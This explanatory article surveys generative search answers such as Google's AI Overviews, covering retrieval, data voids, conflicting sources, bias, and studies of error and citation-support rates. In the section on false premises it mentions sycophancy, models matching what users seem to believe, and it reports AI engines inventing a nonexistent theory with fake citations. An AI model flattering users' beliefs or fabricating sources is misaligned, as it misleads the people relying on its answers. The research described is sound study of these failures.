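# Over-reliance on AI search answers and the spread of misinformation

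## What are generative search answers, and what counts as relying on them too much?

Generative search is web search in which a language model writes a direct answer from web pages the search engine has retrieved, usually with links to those pages. A language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large amount of text and produces new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The most widely seen generative answers are Google's AI Overviews, summaries that appear above Google's ordinary results for some queries. Google's AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and ChatGPT (when it searches the web) also produce generative answers.

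People like these answers because they are quick. Some answers are wrong, at rates that vary widely by product and test, and a wrong sentence looks much like a right one. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong answer. This can spread misinformation because one search engine can give the same false statement to everyone who asks a similar question, and some of those people may pass it on.

### From a question to an answer

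When someone types a query such as "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", an example from Google's guide for website owners, Google's software first determines whether to show an AI answer, called an AI Overview. According to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), an overview should appear only where it adds something to the ordinary results and the company has high confidence in its quality. Google tries not to show overviews on dangerous or highly sensitive topics or on "data voids", topics with few reliable pages, and it may also withhold them on breaking news. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, point out that Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders can learn the rule only by running many queries and counting how often an overview appears.

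To answer a query, the model may generate several related searches and run them at the same time, which Google calls query fan-out. Google's examples for a question about a weedy lawn are searches for good herbicides, chemical-free ways to clear the weeds, and ways to keep them from growing in the first place. The system then runs four searches for one query, and the three it added shape the answer, which will probably discuss herbicides whether or not the person had them in mind. In AI Mode, a research feature called Deep Search can issue hundreds of searches for a single question, according to Google's May 2025 announcement *AI in Search*.

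Google's ranking systems, which also order its ordinary results, pick pages from its index of the web. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, then writes a summary of those pages, called an AI Overview. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation because the system retrieves documents for the model to write from. The summaries are short but dense. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) found a median length of 67 words, and Xu and colleagues counted a median of 12 individual factual claims per overview.

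The last part of an overview is its links. Every overview that Xu and colleagues collected had at least one, and the median was eight. Google presents the linked pages as support for the answer, but they may not contain the information in it. Researchers use the term "citation support" for whether they do. An answer can have citation support and still be false, as when an overview accurately repeats the wrong dose of weedkiller from a gardening site.

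A list of links leaves more of this work to the reader. The search engine still ranks the pages, but the reader chooses which to open, sees who published them, and may notice that two of them disagree. In an overview, the model has already merged the pages into one text. Readers can't count on finding all the cited sources by scrolling down to the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that, on average, 29.8% of the websites cited in an overview were missing from the first page of ordinary results for the same query.

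A chatbot that answers from memory, by contrast, writes from patterns it learned in training, so it has no page to cite and no information about events after its training data ends. It is also prone to hallucination, which means making statements that neither its sources nor the facts support. Retrieval gives the model current text to work from and gives the reader something to check. On that basis, Google said in 2025 that AI Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other language-model products might. However, its help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, warns that they "can and will make mistakes". Both statements can be true, because retrieval can prevent some kinds of error and leave others in place. Many chatbots now also search the web when a question seems to need it, so the same product may answer one question from memory and the next from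 retrieved pages.

### How search engines came to answer questions

Search engines gave direct answers before they used language models to write them. In 2012 Google introduced its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things, and began showing panels of these facts beside the results. By 2014 search engines were widely using featured snippets, which are passages copied word for word from one high-ranking page and placed above the links. A snippet could be wrong, but its wording came from one identifiable page.

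In February 2023, Microsoft released a chat version of its Bing search engine that wrote new text from several pages at once. Google began testing its own version in May 2023 and released it in the United States as AI Overviews in May 2024. AI Mode followed as an opt-in experiment in March 2025, and Google opened it to all US users that May. AI Mode fills the whole page with a longer answer and takes follow-up questions. In *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, the search marketer Haynes (2026) concludes from the company's results that AI Mode, AI Overviews and ordinary search are turning into one product.

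People can see these answers without seeking them out. Google treats overviews as a core part of search and offers no setting to turn them off, although a user can pick a "Web" filter after searching to see only links. Someone who opens a chatbot has chosen to ask a machine, but a person searching Google may not realise that a machine wrote the reply.

### Misinformation, trust and reliance

Suppose the overview about the lawn says that a certain weedkiller is safe for dogs as soon as it dries, and this is false. The statement is misinformation, which means false or misleading information whatever the intent behind it. This is true whether the model garbled a correct page or copied an incorrect one. Now suppose the manufacturer knew the claim was false and published dozens of pages repeating it to convince buyers. That is disinformation, which means false or misleading information that someone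 spreads in order to deceive. The overview could show the same sentence in both cases, but the distinction matters later for working out who is to blame and what would stop the false claim.

Trust and reliance are easy to confuse. Trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people how credible they find an answer. Reliance is a behaviour, which they measure by observing whether people act on an answer or adopt it. Suppose a dog owner says in a survey that she does not trust AI summaries, but later sprays her lawn and lets the dog out after an hour because an AI overview suggested this was safe. She has relied completely on a tool she distrusts. Her neighbour rates the same summaries as highly credible but still reads the label on the bottle, so he trusts the tool without relying on it.

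Surveys suggest that there are others like the dog owner. In the Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, which covers six countries, half of the people who encounter AI search answers said they trust them. In the institute's 2026 survey, 44% of people who use chatbots for news said they trust what they get, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. More than half of these users therefore get news from a source they do not say they trust. Some of them may be neutral rather than distrustful, and people can use a chatbot without believing everything it produces, so the figure does not measure reliance, but it does suggest that a survey of trust is a poor guide to what people do.

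A person over-relies on a tool by accepting a wrong answer and under-relies by rejecting a right one. If the tool is right on 90 questions out of 100, a person who accepts every answer over-relies 10 times, while a person who rejects every answer under-relies 90 times. Both errors have to be counted, because a warning label that moved people from accepting everything to rejecting everything would eliminate over-reliance but leave them worse informed.

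Under this definition, the dog owner over-relied because the overview was wrong. Had it been right, the same unchecked decision would not have counted, although she would have been just as careless. Researchers accept this awkward result because it lets them measure over-reliance in experiments, where they know the correct answer and can see whether the participant adopted the wrong one. Measuring it outside the laboratory is much harder. A browsing log can show that someone saw an overview and then left the page, but not what the person believed or whether the overview was true.

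### How many people see these answers

EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026) reports that, by Google's count, AI Overviews passed 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026. Google had put the figure at more than a billion in March 2025. AI Mode has over a billion monthly users, according to the Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*. These totals don't measure how often each person sees an AI answer.

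Independent figures for people rather than accounts are broadly consistent. In mid-2025, 54% of respondents across the Reuters Institute's six countries recalled seeing an AI answer to one of their searches in the past week, with 61% in the United States and 64% in the United Kingdom. Pew used browsing records instead of memory to track 900 US adults through March 2025, and found that 58% had made at least one Google search that produced an AI summary. Panel members who never searched Google on a tracked device that month lower this figure. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same records and shows that all 91,121 visits to Google search pages came from 647 of the 900. Roughly four in five of those 647 people saw a summary.

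Published estimates of the share of searches that produce an AI answer seem to conflict. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 11,372 real queries in autumn 2024 and again in 2025. In the United States, overviews appeared on 42% of them the first time and 67% the second. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 queries from Google's public list of trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an overview on 13.7%. In April 2025, Pew Research Center reran the searches its panel had typed and found a summary on 18%.

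| Study | Queries | When | Share with an AI answer | Share among questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aral and colleagues | 11,372 sampled queries, about two-thirds of them questions | 2024 and 2025 | 42%, then 67% (US) | 74% (seven countries, 2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending queries, about 8% of them questions | March–April 2026 | 13.7% | 64.7% |
| Pew Research Center | 68,879 searches by a US panel | March 2025 | 18% | 60% |

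Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used different shares of questions among their queries. Their rates for questions alone, shown in the last column, are fairly close, even though the three studies define a question differently and ran at different times between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Almost nine-tenths of the queries that Aral and colleagues used came from three collections built largely around questions, one of them from the question-and-answer site Quora. Xu and colleagues used trending searches, which are mostly names and fixtures, and sport alone made up 51% of their sample. Their rate for queries that weren't questions was 9.5%. If two-thirds of their queries had been questions, with the same rates for each type, their overall rate would have been about 46%, closing about three-fifths of the gap with the 67%. The topics of trending searches may explain part of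 the rest, since Google is wary of showing overviews on fast-moving news.

The three figures are useful for different purposes. Because Aral and colleagues held the queries fixed, the rise from 42% to 67% reflects changes Google made rather than changes in how people search. However, the 67% figure describes a test set with many questions, not all searches. The Pew figure is the best of the three for ordinary use because it is based on queries real people typed during a normal month, but it is old enough to predate the general release of AI Mode. All three studies exclude AI Mode and chatbots, so they understate how often people get machine-written answers.

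AI overviews spread less abruptly than Aral and colleagues' reported growth from 7 countries to 229 suggests. In 2024 they ran their queries only from the seven countries where overviews were then available, and in 2025 they ran them from 243. Google announced an extension to more than 100 countries on 28 October 2024, while the first round was still running. The expansion was also uneven. In most countries with overviews in 2025, they appeared on 55% to 70% of the queries, but they appeared on only 7.4% in Iceland and on none in France.

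How often overviews appear also depends on the topic. Xu and colleagues found them on 7.5% of trending political queries and 26.6% of health queries. Aral and colleagues found the sharpest change in Covid queries, where the share rose from 1% to 66% between two snapshots most of a year apart. They attribute the rise to the Trump administration's January 2025 order ending federal efforts against online misinformation. The timing fits, but two snapshots cannot show when the change happened, and only 74 of the queries mentioned Covid.

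Phrasing is still the strongest influence a searcher has on whether an AI overview appears. In the spring 2026 data, queries that began with "how" brought up an overview 84.3% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two-word queries. Xu and colleagues suspect that people who type full questions tend to know less about the topic and depend more on the answer they get. If so, the people least able to spot a bad answer would see the most AI answers. The study could not test this because all its queries came from an automated crawler.

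## How does an answer built from web pages come out false or biased?

An AI answer can go wrong at any step between the question and the finished text. The person may ask about something that doesn't exist, the search may find only bad pages, and the model may misread good pages or add details of its own. Google blamed most errors on misread queries, misread wording on web pages and a shortage of good information in *AI Overviews*, a blog post published soon after the feature's US launch in 2024. Outside researchers have found the same problems and several others.

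### Questions that assume something false

Memon and West (2024), in *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, asked two AI search engines, Perplexity and Arc Search, about "Jevin's theory of social echoes". No such theory exists, but both engines described it confidently and gave fake citations. A traditional search engine can return no results, but a language model writes a likely continuation of its input, and a question about a theory is likely to be followed by a description of it.

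Most false premises are more ordinary. Someone who asks whether a food cures a disease has often heard that it does. *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three ordinary search engines, three language models without web access and three AI overview products on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search logs. The true answer was yes for 8,385 questions and no for the other 3,780. Because search engines return links rather than a single answer, the researchers assumed a reader who accepts the first page with a clear yes or no. All nine systems did better when the true answer was yes.

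| Type of system | Correct when the answer is yes | Correct when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search engines | over 88% | 32% to 45% |
| Language models without search | over 77% | under 65% |
| AI overviews | over 82% | under 60% |

These figures exclude cases where the system gave no definite answer. Overall accuracy on the same basis was between 73% and 79%, not far above the 69% that a program would have scored on the full set by answering yes to every question.

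Liu and colleagues suggest two causes, neither of which they have tested. Web pages may state that something is true more often than that it is false, so supporting pages are easier to find than contradicting ones. Language models also tend to give answers that match what the user seems to believe, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

The gap was widest in ordinary search, where no language model writes an answer, which suggests that the pages and their ranking are a large part of the problem. Accuracy on the "no" questions hardly changed when the researchers simulated a reader who reads more pages and follows the majority of the first three clear ones. However, models without web access also showed a gap, so search cannot be the only cause. Some of the difference between systems may also come from the scoring, because the language models that labelled the search results and overviews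 matched human judges on 80% of a sample of search results, compared with 86% for overviews.

### Searches that find only poor pages

A sensible question can still lead to bad material if few good pages exist. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) introduced the name "data void" for search terms whose relevant pages are scarce, missing or deeply problematic. Its example of a harmless data void is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Google and Bing each reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page consisted mostly of entries that weather, property and directory sites generate automatically for every town in the country.

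Poor pages rise to the top in a data void, where little information is available, because they have little competition. In Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024), boyd recalls that search engines never showed users a notice that there was too little information, because their designers built them to return something.

The later edition, Golebiewski and boyd (2019), in *Data Voids*, describes five situations that create voids:

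- News breaks, and people search for a name before reporters have published much about it.
- Someone coins a new term and publishes most of the pages that use it.
- A term goes out of date, so writers drop it while people still search for it.
- Political camps use different words for related ideas, so each set of words leads to a separate set of pages.
- A disturbing query has always returned bad pages, and nobody has published better ones.

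Manipulators exploit topics that few web pages cover, but these gaps can also mislead people by accident. In 2024 an AI Overview answered the question "How many rocks should I eat?" with "at least one a day", as The Decoder reported. According to Google, practically nobody had asked the question before screenshots of the answer spread, and almost no serious page discussed it. The search found a satirical article, which 9to5Google traced to The Onion, on the website of a geological software company that had republished it. Someone looking at a list of links might have noticed how few pages addressed the question. The overview hid this, because an answer can look the same however many pages it draws on.

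A more harmful case may have a similar cause. Campaign for Accountability's *AI Chatbots Point Women to Unproven and Unethical “Abortion Pill Reversal”* (2025) found that leading AI answer engines regularly directed women to an anti-abortion hotline that promotes a hormone treatment medical bodies consider unproven and potentially harmful. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Tip to Users Seeking Abortion Reversal* (2025) lists tools from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Perplexity and xAI among those tested. The cause is not established, but the treatment's promoters use the phrase "abortion pill reversal", so a search for those words may favour their pages.

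Data voids also help explain why the same product can do well on one news story and badly on another. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) reports that all but one of the leading chatbots correctly described the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, which news organisations covered heavily in many languages. The chatbots did worse on obscure stories, and in Russian, Chinese and Spanish. Sadeghi works for NewsGuard, which sells AI companies data on false claims and so benefits if they see a problem. Still, we would expect this pattern if answers depend on how much good coverage the search can find.

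### Jokes that become advice

Another overview from 2024 recommended using glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Google attributed such answers to sarcastic forum posts, and 9to5Google names Reddit as the forum in this case. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reports that some of the strange answers came from spoof comments about ten years old. A data void doesn't explain the glue answer well, since the web has plenty of serious pages about pizza.

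A person reading a forum can see the other replies and the tone of the discussion, so they have a good chance of spotting a joke. A model may see much less. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein built a test system that removed each page's layout and images, then kept only the passage that best matched the question, about 365 words on average. Google does not publish these details of its own system, but any system that works this way would discard many of the signs that a post is a joke. The article about eating rocks had already lost one such sign, its place on a famous humour site, when a geology software company republished it.

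Google responded by limiting satire in overviews, restricting forum posts where they could mislead users, and improving its detection of nonsensical queries. It also pointed out that many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. Viral screenshots are therefore weak evidence, although Google acknowledged the rock and glue answers.

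### Conditions that go missing

A model can also turn a reliable page into a false statement. In November 2023, Memon and West typed "problems with abo rt", with a stray space, into the test version of what became AI Overviews. According to the answer, having an abortion meant four times the risk of infection and 2.4 times the risk of heavy bleeding after birth. The answer cited an article in the Texas Tribune, a news site.

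The answer gave a genuine link to a reputable source and copied the article's figures accurately, but it applied them to the opposite group. In the study, which concerned women whose waters had broken too early, those who waited had higher risks than those who ended the pregnancy.

The article's wording suggests how this happened. Its key sentence reads "they were four times as likely to develop an infection", and only the previous sentence identifies who "they" are. According to Memon and West, the system copied parts of the article and generated the rest from the search query. Since the query was about abortion, the system replaced "they" with women who had had an abortion.

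Small changes to the query made a large difference. "Problems with abortion" produced a credible answer with appropriate sources, while "problems with aborting pregnancy" produced no AI answer. A single case on a test product cannot show how common the error is, but it does show that an answer can cite a real, good source and still be wrong.

For the query "beneficial effects of nicotine", the same product listed better mood and concentration, citing an article about why smoking is addictive. In the article, these effects occur at first, before regular use leads to withdrawal, but the answer left out that condition.

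Giving the model more of the page can prevent some of these errors. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) found that the short extracts in Google's results often leave out essential context. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars.

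### Pages that disagree

Even with full articles, a model can mishandle disagreements between sources. Cattan and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected 458 questions that were likely to produce conflicting search results, with about nine pages for each. One question was when season 5 of the television series *Prison Break* came out. Some pages correctly gave 4 April 2017, and one wrongly gave 30 May, the date of the final episode. A model's answer was that the season premiered on 4 April and "was released" on 30 May. The answer presented the correct date and the wrong one as two separate facts, each with a citation.

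The proper response depends on why the pages disagree. If one page is out of date, the answer should use the newer one. If experts hold different opinions, it should describe the disagreement. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash in its "thinking" mode, the best of the models tested, responded properly when it was simply told to answer and when it had to identify the type of conflict first.

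| What the pages contain | Proper response | Plain instruction | Conflict identified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same answer | State it clearly | 78.4% | 74.7% |
| Different answers that are compatible | Combine them | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| An outdated or false answer beside a right one | Give the right one | 74.2% | 75.8% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Describe both sides | 36.2% | 73.3% |

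The model did worst by far on conflicting opinions, often giving only one side or strongly favouring it. Its score doubled when it had to identify the conflict first, so it could present both sides but usually didn't without that step. Checking citations would have missed most of these failures. With the plain instruction, the pages supported 96.2% of the model's factual sentences, but only 68.3% of its answers handled the conflict properly. Newer models may do better. The study also provides little evidence about false pages, since only five of the 458 questions had one in the results.

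Models should sound less certain when the pages they draw on conflict, but they do not reliably do so. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) tested several models and found that conflicting evidence had no statistically significant effect on their confidence overall. Only GPT-4o, when asked to state its confidence in words, became less confident as its accuracy fell.

### How models choose between conflicting pages

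Wan and colleagues ran an early study of why a model's answer agrees with one page rather than another. They gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 a disputed question, for example whether aspartame is linked to cancer, with one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no". They repeated this with many pairs of passages, in both orders, and calculated each passage's "win rate", the share of pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer.

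Most of the models favoured passages that closely matched the wording or subject of the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral did not help a passage and sometimes hurt it, though people often treat both as signs of quality. Adding a line saying that the passage was about the question made the models favour it much more often. GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, was a partial exception because its choices did not closely track a passage's similarity to the question.

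These models are now several generations old. The researchers did not show them the passages' web addresses, so the models had no direct information for preferring a government site to a blog.

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 newer models whose weights are publicly available. The researchers invented people, places and products so that the models could not have learned the answers in training. They gave each model two tables that disagreed on one fact, such as a person's nationality, and had it choose between them. They then added source names and measured how much the model's probability of choosing one version changed. If the probability rose from 50% to 60% when a government agency was named as the source of that version and a social media user as the source of the other, the model's preference for the agency was 10 percentage points.

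Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The earlier study tested the text of a page, while Schuster and colleagues tested the name attached to it, so the findings do not conflict.

Repetition easily overturned the models' preference for institutions. When a table from a single social media user appeared twice, every model sided with it over the government agency, and the average swing was 30 points. The swing was similar, at 34 points, when two different users each had a separate copy of the table. But when the researchers showed the table once and listed both users above it, the swing was only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number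 of independent sources.

Websites often repeat claims copied from one another, so this weakness could matter in practice. Telling the models to ignore repetition and consider credibility reduced the effect but usually did not remove it. In one small model, extra training combined with a reminder to consider credibility cut the effect by nearly four-fifths. The experiment was artificial because the models read neat tables instead of articles, chose from fixed options and could not reason step by step. A commercial search product might also remove duplicate pages before the model receives them.

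Nothing in the tables showed which version was right, but most models rarely chose "Can't be answered" when the researchers added that option.

### Details from the model's memory

A model answering from web pages can mix in what it learned in training. For example, the engines had no page about the invented theory of social echoes to summarise, so they produced the details themselves. The fake citations made those details look as if they came from research.

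Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) warn in *Large Language Models as Search Engines* that an AI search system may invent an answer and attribute it to a real source. They cite court documents from the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. A reader who recognises the newspaper's name may see no reason to check whether the cited article contains the claim.

What a model learned in training can also influence how it uses the pages. Wan and colleagues note that, in earlier experiments, models mostly accepted what a retrieved page contained even when it contradicted their training. But when two pages disagree, models tend to favour the one that matches their training, according to research cited by Schuster and colleagues. This is useful if the training was right, but harmful if the facts have changed since.

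### Bias without a false statement

An answer can be biased even if every sentence in it is true, because the system chooses which pages to use and which points to include. Aral and colleagues compared the sources in AI Overviews with the ordinary search results for the same queries. The overviews linked more often to the thousand most visited websites and less often to smaller ones. They also cited more sources with low credibility ratings, though not every AI product does. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that AI-written corrections to posts on the social network X cited more high-credibility sources than corrections written by people.

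The overviews also cited fewer left-leaning sources and more right-leaning and centrist ones than ordinary results did. This does not show that the answers lean right, because ordinary results may have a leaning of their own. The political ratings come from one organisation, Media Bias/Fact Check, and cover only about a fifth of the websites. The researchers also counted sites rated "pro-science" as centrist, so part of the increase in centrist sources could come from overviews citing more science sites.

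The same study found that, across 2.8 million search results, AI overviews contained less variety than ordinary results in every topic category. The researchers split each overview into sentences or bullet points, and each page of ordinary results into its short extracts. They used a language model to turn each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how far apart the pieces were on average.

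A single author's sentences usually resemble each other more than extracts from ten websites do, which could explain why overviews scored lower on variety. To test this, the researchers had another model rewrite a quarter of the sample, both overviews and ordinary results, in a uniform style, and the gap in variety grew. But a page can have varied content without a range of opinions. Golebiewski and boyd point out that "subway" can mean a train or a sandwich chain. A results page that mixed the two would score high on variety even if it gave only one point of view on each. The finding shows that overviews cover a narrower range of content, but not whether they include fewer opinions.

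The user's own wording can narrow an answer further, even before the system retrieves anything. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), cited by Aral and colleagues, compared AI search with conventional search in experiments. People using AI search asked for and read a narrower set of views, and an AI that expressed opinions tended to reinforce what users already believed.

The user's framing does not always determine which pages the search returns. Wan and colleagues searched Google for opposing statements, such as that aspartame is safe and that it is harmful, and got many of the same pages for both. The model can still select whatever suits the question from those pages, as it did with the supposed benefits of nicotine.

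In other cases the bias is already on the web. Memon and West asked Perplexity for gift ideas for a seven-year-old boy and a seven-year-old girl. The boy's list had science toys, outdoor toys and puzzles, while the girl's had arts and crafts and a soap-making kit. Ordinary Google results were similar, so AI search did not create this bias. Someone shopping for one child would be unlikely to notice it because they would have no reason to run the other search.

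### What retrieval fixes

Retrieval can supply recent facts that a model's training data lacks, but it can't ensure that the model uses them well. In one of Cattan and colleagues' examples, the search results for how many people had visited the International Space Station included a page with the current figure, 279 as of March 2024. One answer instead gave the May 2022 figure of 258 and added that other sources put the number at over 260.

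In the Chinese audit, language models without web access failed to give a definite answer to between 24% and 57% of the questions, compared with 18% to 24% for AI overviews. When the overviews did give a definite answer, they were right about 74% of the time, no better than the unaided models, which ranged from 73% to 79%. The comparison is imperfect, because the overviews may run on different models and the researchers explicitly offered the unaided models "uncertain" as an option. Still, the overviews gave people more correct answers mainly by answering more questions, so they also gave more wrong ones.

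## How often are the answers wrong?

Published estimates range from about one answer in ten to nearly one in two, largely because researchers count different things. Some check whether the answer is factually accurate, and others check only whether the cited pages support it. A third group starts with a false claim already circulating, such as a faked photograph, and checks whether the system repeats it.

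One AI Overview shows how these measures can differ. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a syndicated New York Times article. The overview cited three pages: a Facebook post with no opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. The answer was false but partly supported, because the Wikipedia page included 1987. If the overview had answered 1986 and cited only the Facebook post, the answer would have been true but unsupported. A test of known false claims would have missed both problems, because there were no rumours about the museum's opening date.

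### Accuracy on factual questions

The Marley answer comes from the best-known accuracy test of AI Overviews. The New York Times asked Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, to run 4,326 Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, a public OpenAI test. Google's answers were right 85% of the time in October, when its Gemini 2 model handled the hardest questions, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

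Oumi's software took a screenshot of each overview and converted it to text, and GPT-5 compared the answer with the one in SimpleQA. GPT-5 graded only the fact that the question asked for, so an overview could give the right year, get three other details wrong and still count as correct. According to the company's own account, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the 91% refers to the 1,609 Gemini 3 overviews that Oumi could fully assess. Oumi dropped searches that produced no overview and those where it could not find the exact passage behind every citation.

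Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers, that Oumi used one AI to grade another, and that the test's questions aren't what real people search for. Google prefers its own corrected version, which keeps about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on the two versions. That difference is small, but it would still be a third of the 9% error rate. Oumi's staff checked a small sample of the AI grading by hand and found few mistakes.

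The objection about real searches is harder to answer. Ortiz explains in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that OpenAI kept only questions that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. Such questions will probably produce more errors than the things most people look up. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid", though he considers outside tests crucial.

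SimpleQA also excludes breaking news, advice and disputed topics, which could be harder for Google, because every question must have a single undisputed answer that does not change over time. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, saw a headline about a possible lawsuit over the wrestler Hulk Hogan's death and asked Google when Hogan had died. Google showed an overview stating that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a Daily Mail article about it. SimpleQA could not have included this question, because the right answer had recently changed.

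The 91% is therefore a fair measure of how Google handles obscure, settled facts, but not of its overall accuracy. It does suggest that searching helps, since Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's tests. Google says overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first.

Even a repeat of the same test might give a different result, because Google can write a new answer each time someone asks. The new answer may drop an earlier error and introduce another. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches in which the same query came up on different days. In 96% of pairs, Google showed an overview either both times or neither time. But when both searches produced one, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases and the list of cited pages in 0.24%.

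### Tens of millions of errors an hour?

The New York Times article states that Google provides tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles about five trillion searches a year, or 571 million an hour. At a 9% error rate, that would mean 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an AI answer, but most don't. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, repeated the calculation assuming that half of searches produce one, and got 616 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour. The table applies the same error rate to several estimates of how often AI answers appear.

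| Share of searches with an AI answer | Where the share comes from | Wrong answers an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Assumption behind the headline | 51 million |
| 67% | Aral and colleagues, mostly questions | 34 million |
| 50% | Chandler's assumption | 26 million |
| 18% | Pew Research Center, searches by a US panel | 9 million |
| 13.7% | Xu and colleagues, trending queries | 7 million |

The two lowest shares come from the samples most like everyday searches, so seven to nine million is a better estimate than the headline figure. It could be too low if overviews have become more common since Pew collected its data in March 2025. Both shares are also for the United States, while the five trillion searches are worldwide.

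The 9% error rate is the weaker part of the calculation because it comes from questions that OpenAI selected for difficulty. If the rate on ordinary searches were 3%, the total would be two to three million mistakes an hour, but nobody outside Google has measured that rate. The total also counts a wrong opening date for a museum the same as a wrong dose of medicine, and it does not measure how many people believed what they read.

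### Do the cited pages support the answer?

In the largest study of citation support in AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues checked 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split each overview into individual claims, compare each claim with the full text of the cited pages, and give it one of five labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example of a claim in an overview | Share |
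|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states it directly | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | The pages support it only loosely | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon | 2.7% |
| Omitted | None of the retrieved text mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

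The last three labels cover 11.0% of the claims, which the researchers count as unsupported. Unsupported claims can still be true, so this is not an error rate. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets even though none of the cited pages mentioned it. The "incorrect" claims are the most worrying because they contradict a page that the overview cites as evidence, and readers can't notice this unless they open the page.

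Two graduate students checked the model's work. In a sample of 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the model had missed 273 other facts, so about one fact in six went unchecked. The students also reviewed 100 of the model's labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two labels were too favorable to Google. Twenty labels of each kind is a small sample, though. If the model were wrong about one in ten of its "omitted" labels, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 sampled were correct.

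A bigger uncertainty comes from social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which account for about 14% of citations but which the researchers' software skipped. About 60% of the claims labelled incorrect or omitted came from overviews that cited at least one of these sites. If the skipped pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is extreme, so 5.3% is a lower limit on the share after allowing for the skipped pages.

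Some of the apparent failures also came from pages that had changed. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because the queries were about the weather and the forecasts had been updated by the time the software fetched them.

Webb reports much worse results from the Oumi test, in which the cited sources supported only 67% of claims. Part of the gap arises because Oumi checked claims against only the short passage each citation pointed to, along with the page's title and address, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. A claim supported only further down the page would fail Oumi's check but pass theirs. Oumi's questions were also harder. Oumi's method is closer to what a hurried reader would see after clicking a citation, but it probably underestimates how often the information is somewhere on the page.

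The two studies' results are much closer when measured by whole overviews instead of individual claims. In the Oumi test, 39% of overviews gave the right answer and were fully supported by their sources. Xu and colleagues found full support in 41.9% of overviews. Their overviews contained about 13 claims each, compared with three in Oumi's, so each had more chances to include an unsupported claim. Most AI answers can therefore contain something unsupported even when the sources support nearly nine claims in ten.

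According to the Miami Herald, 37% of correct answers lacked full citation support in October 2025 and 56% did in February 2026, even though accuracy improved. These percentages match a comparison of only 158 questions in Webb, but there they are shares of all answers. As shares of correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the questions were few and unusual.

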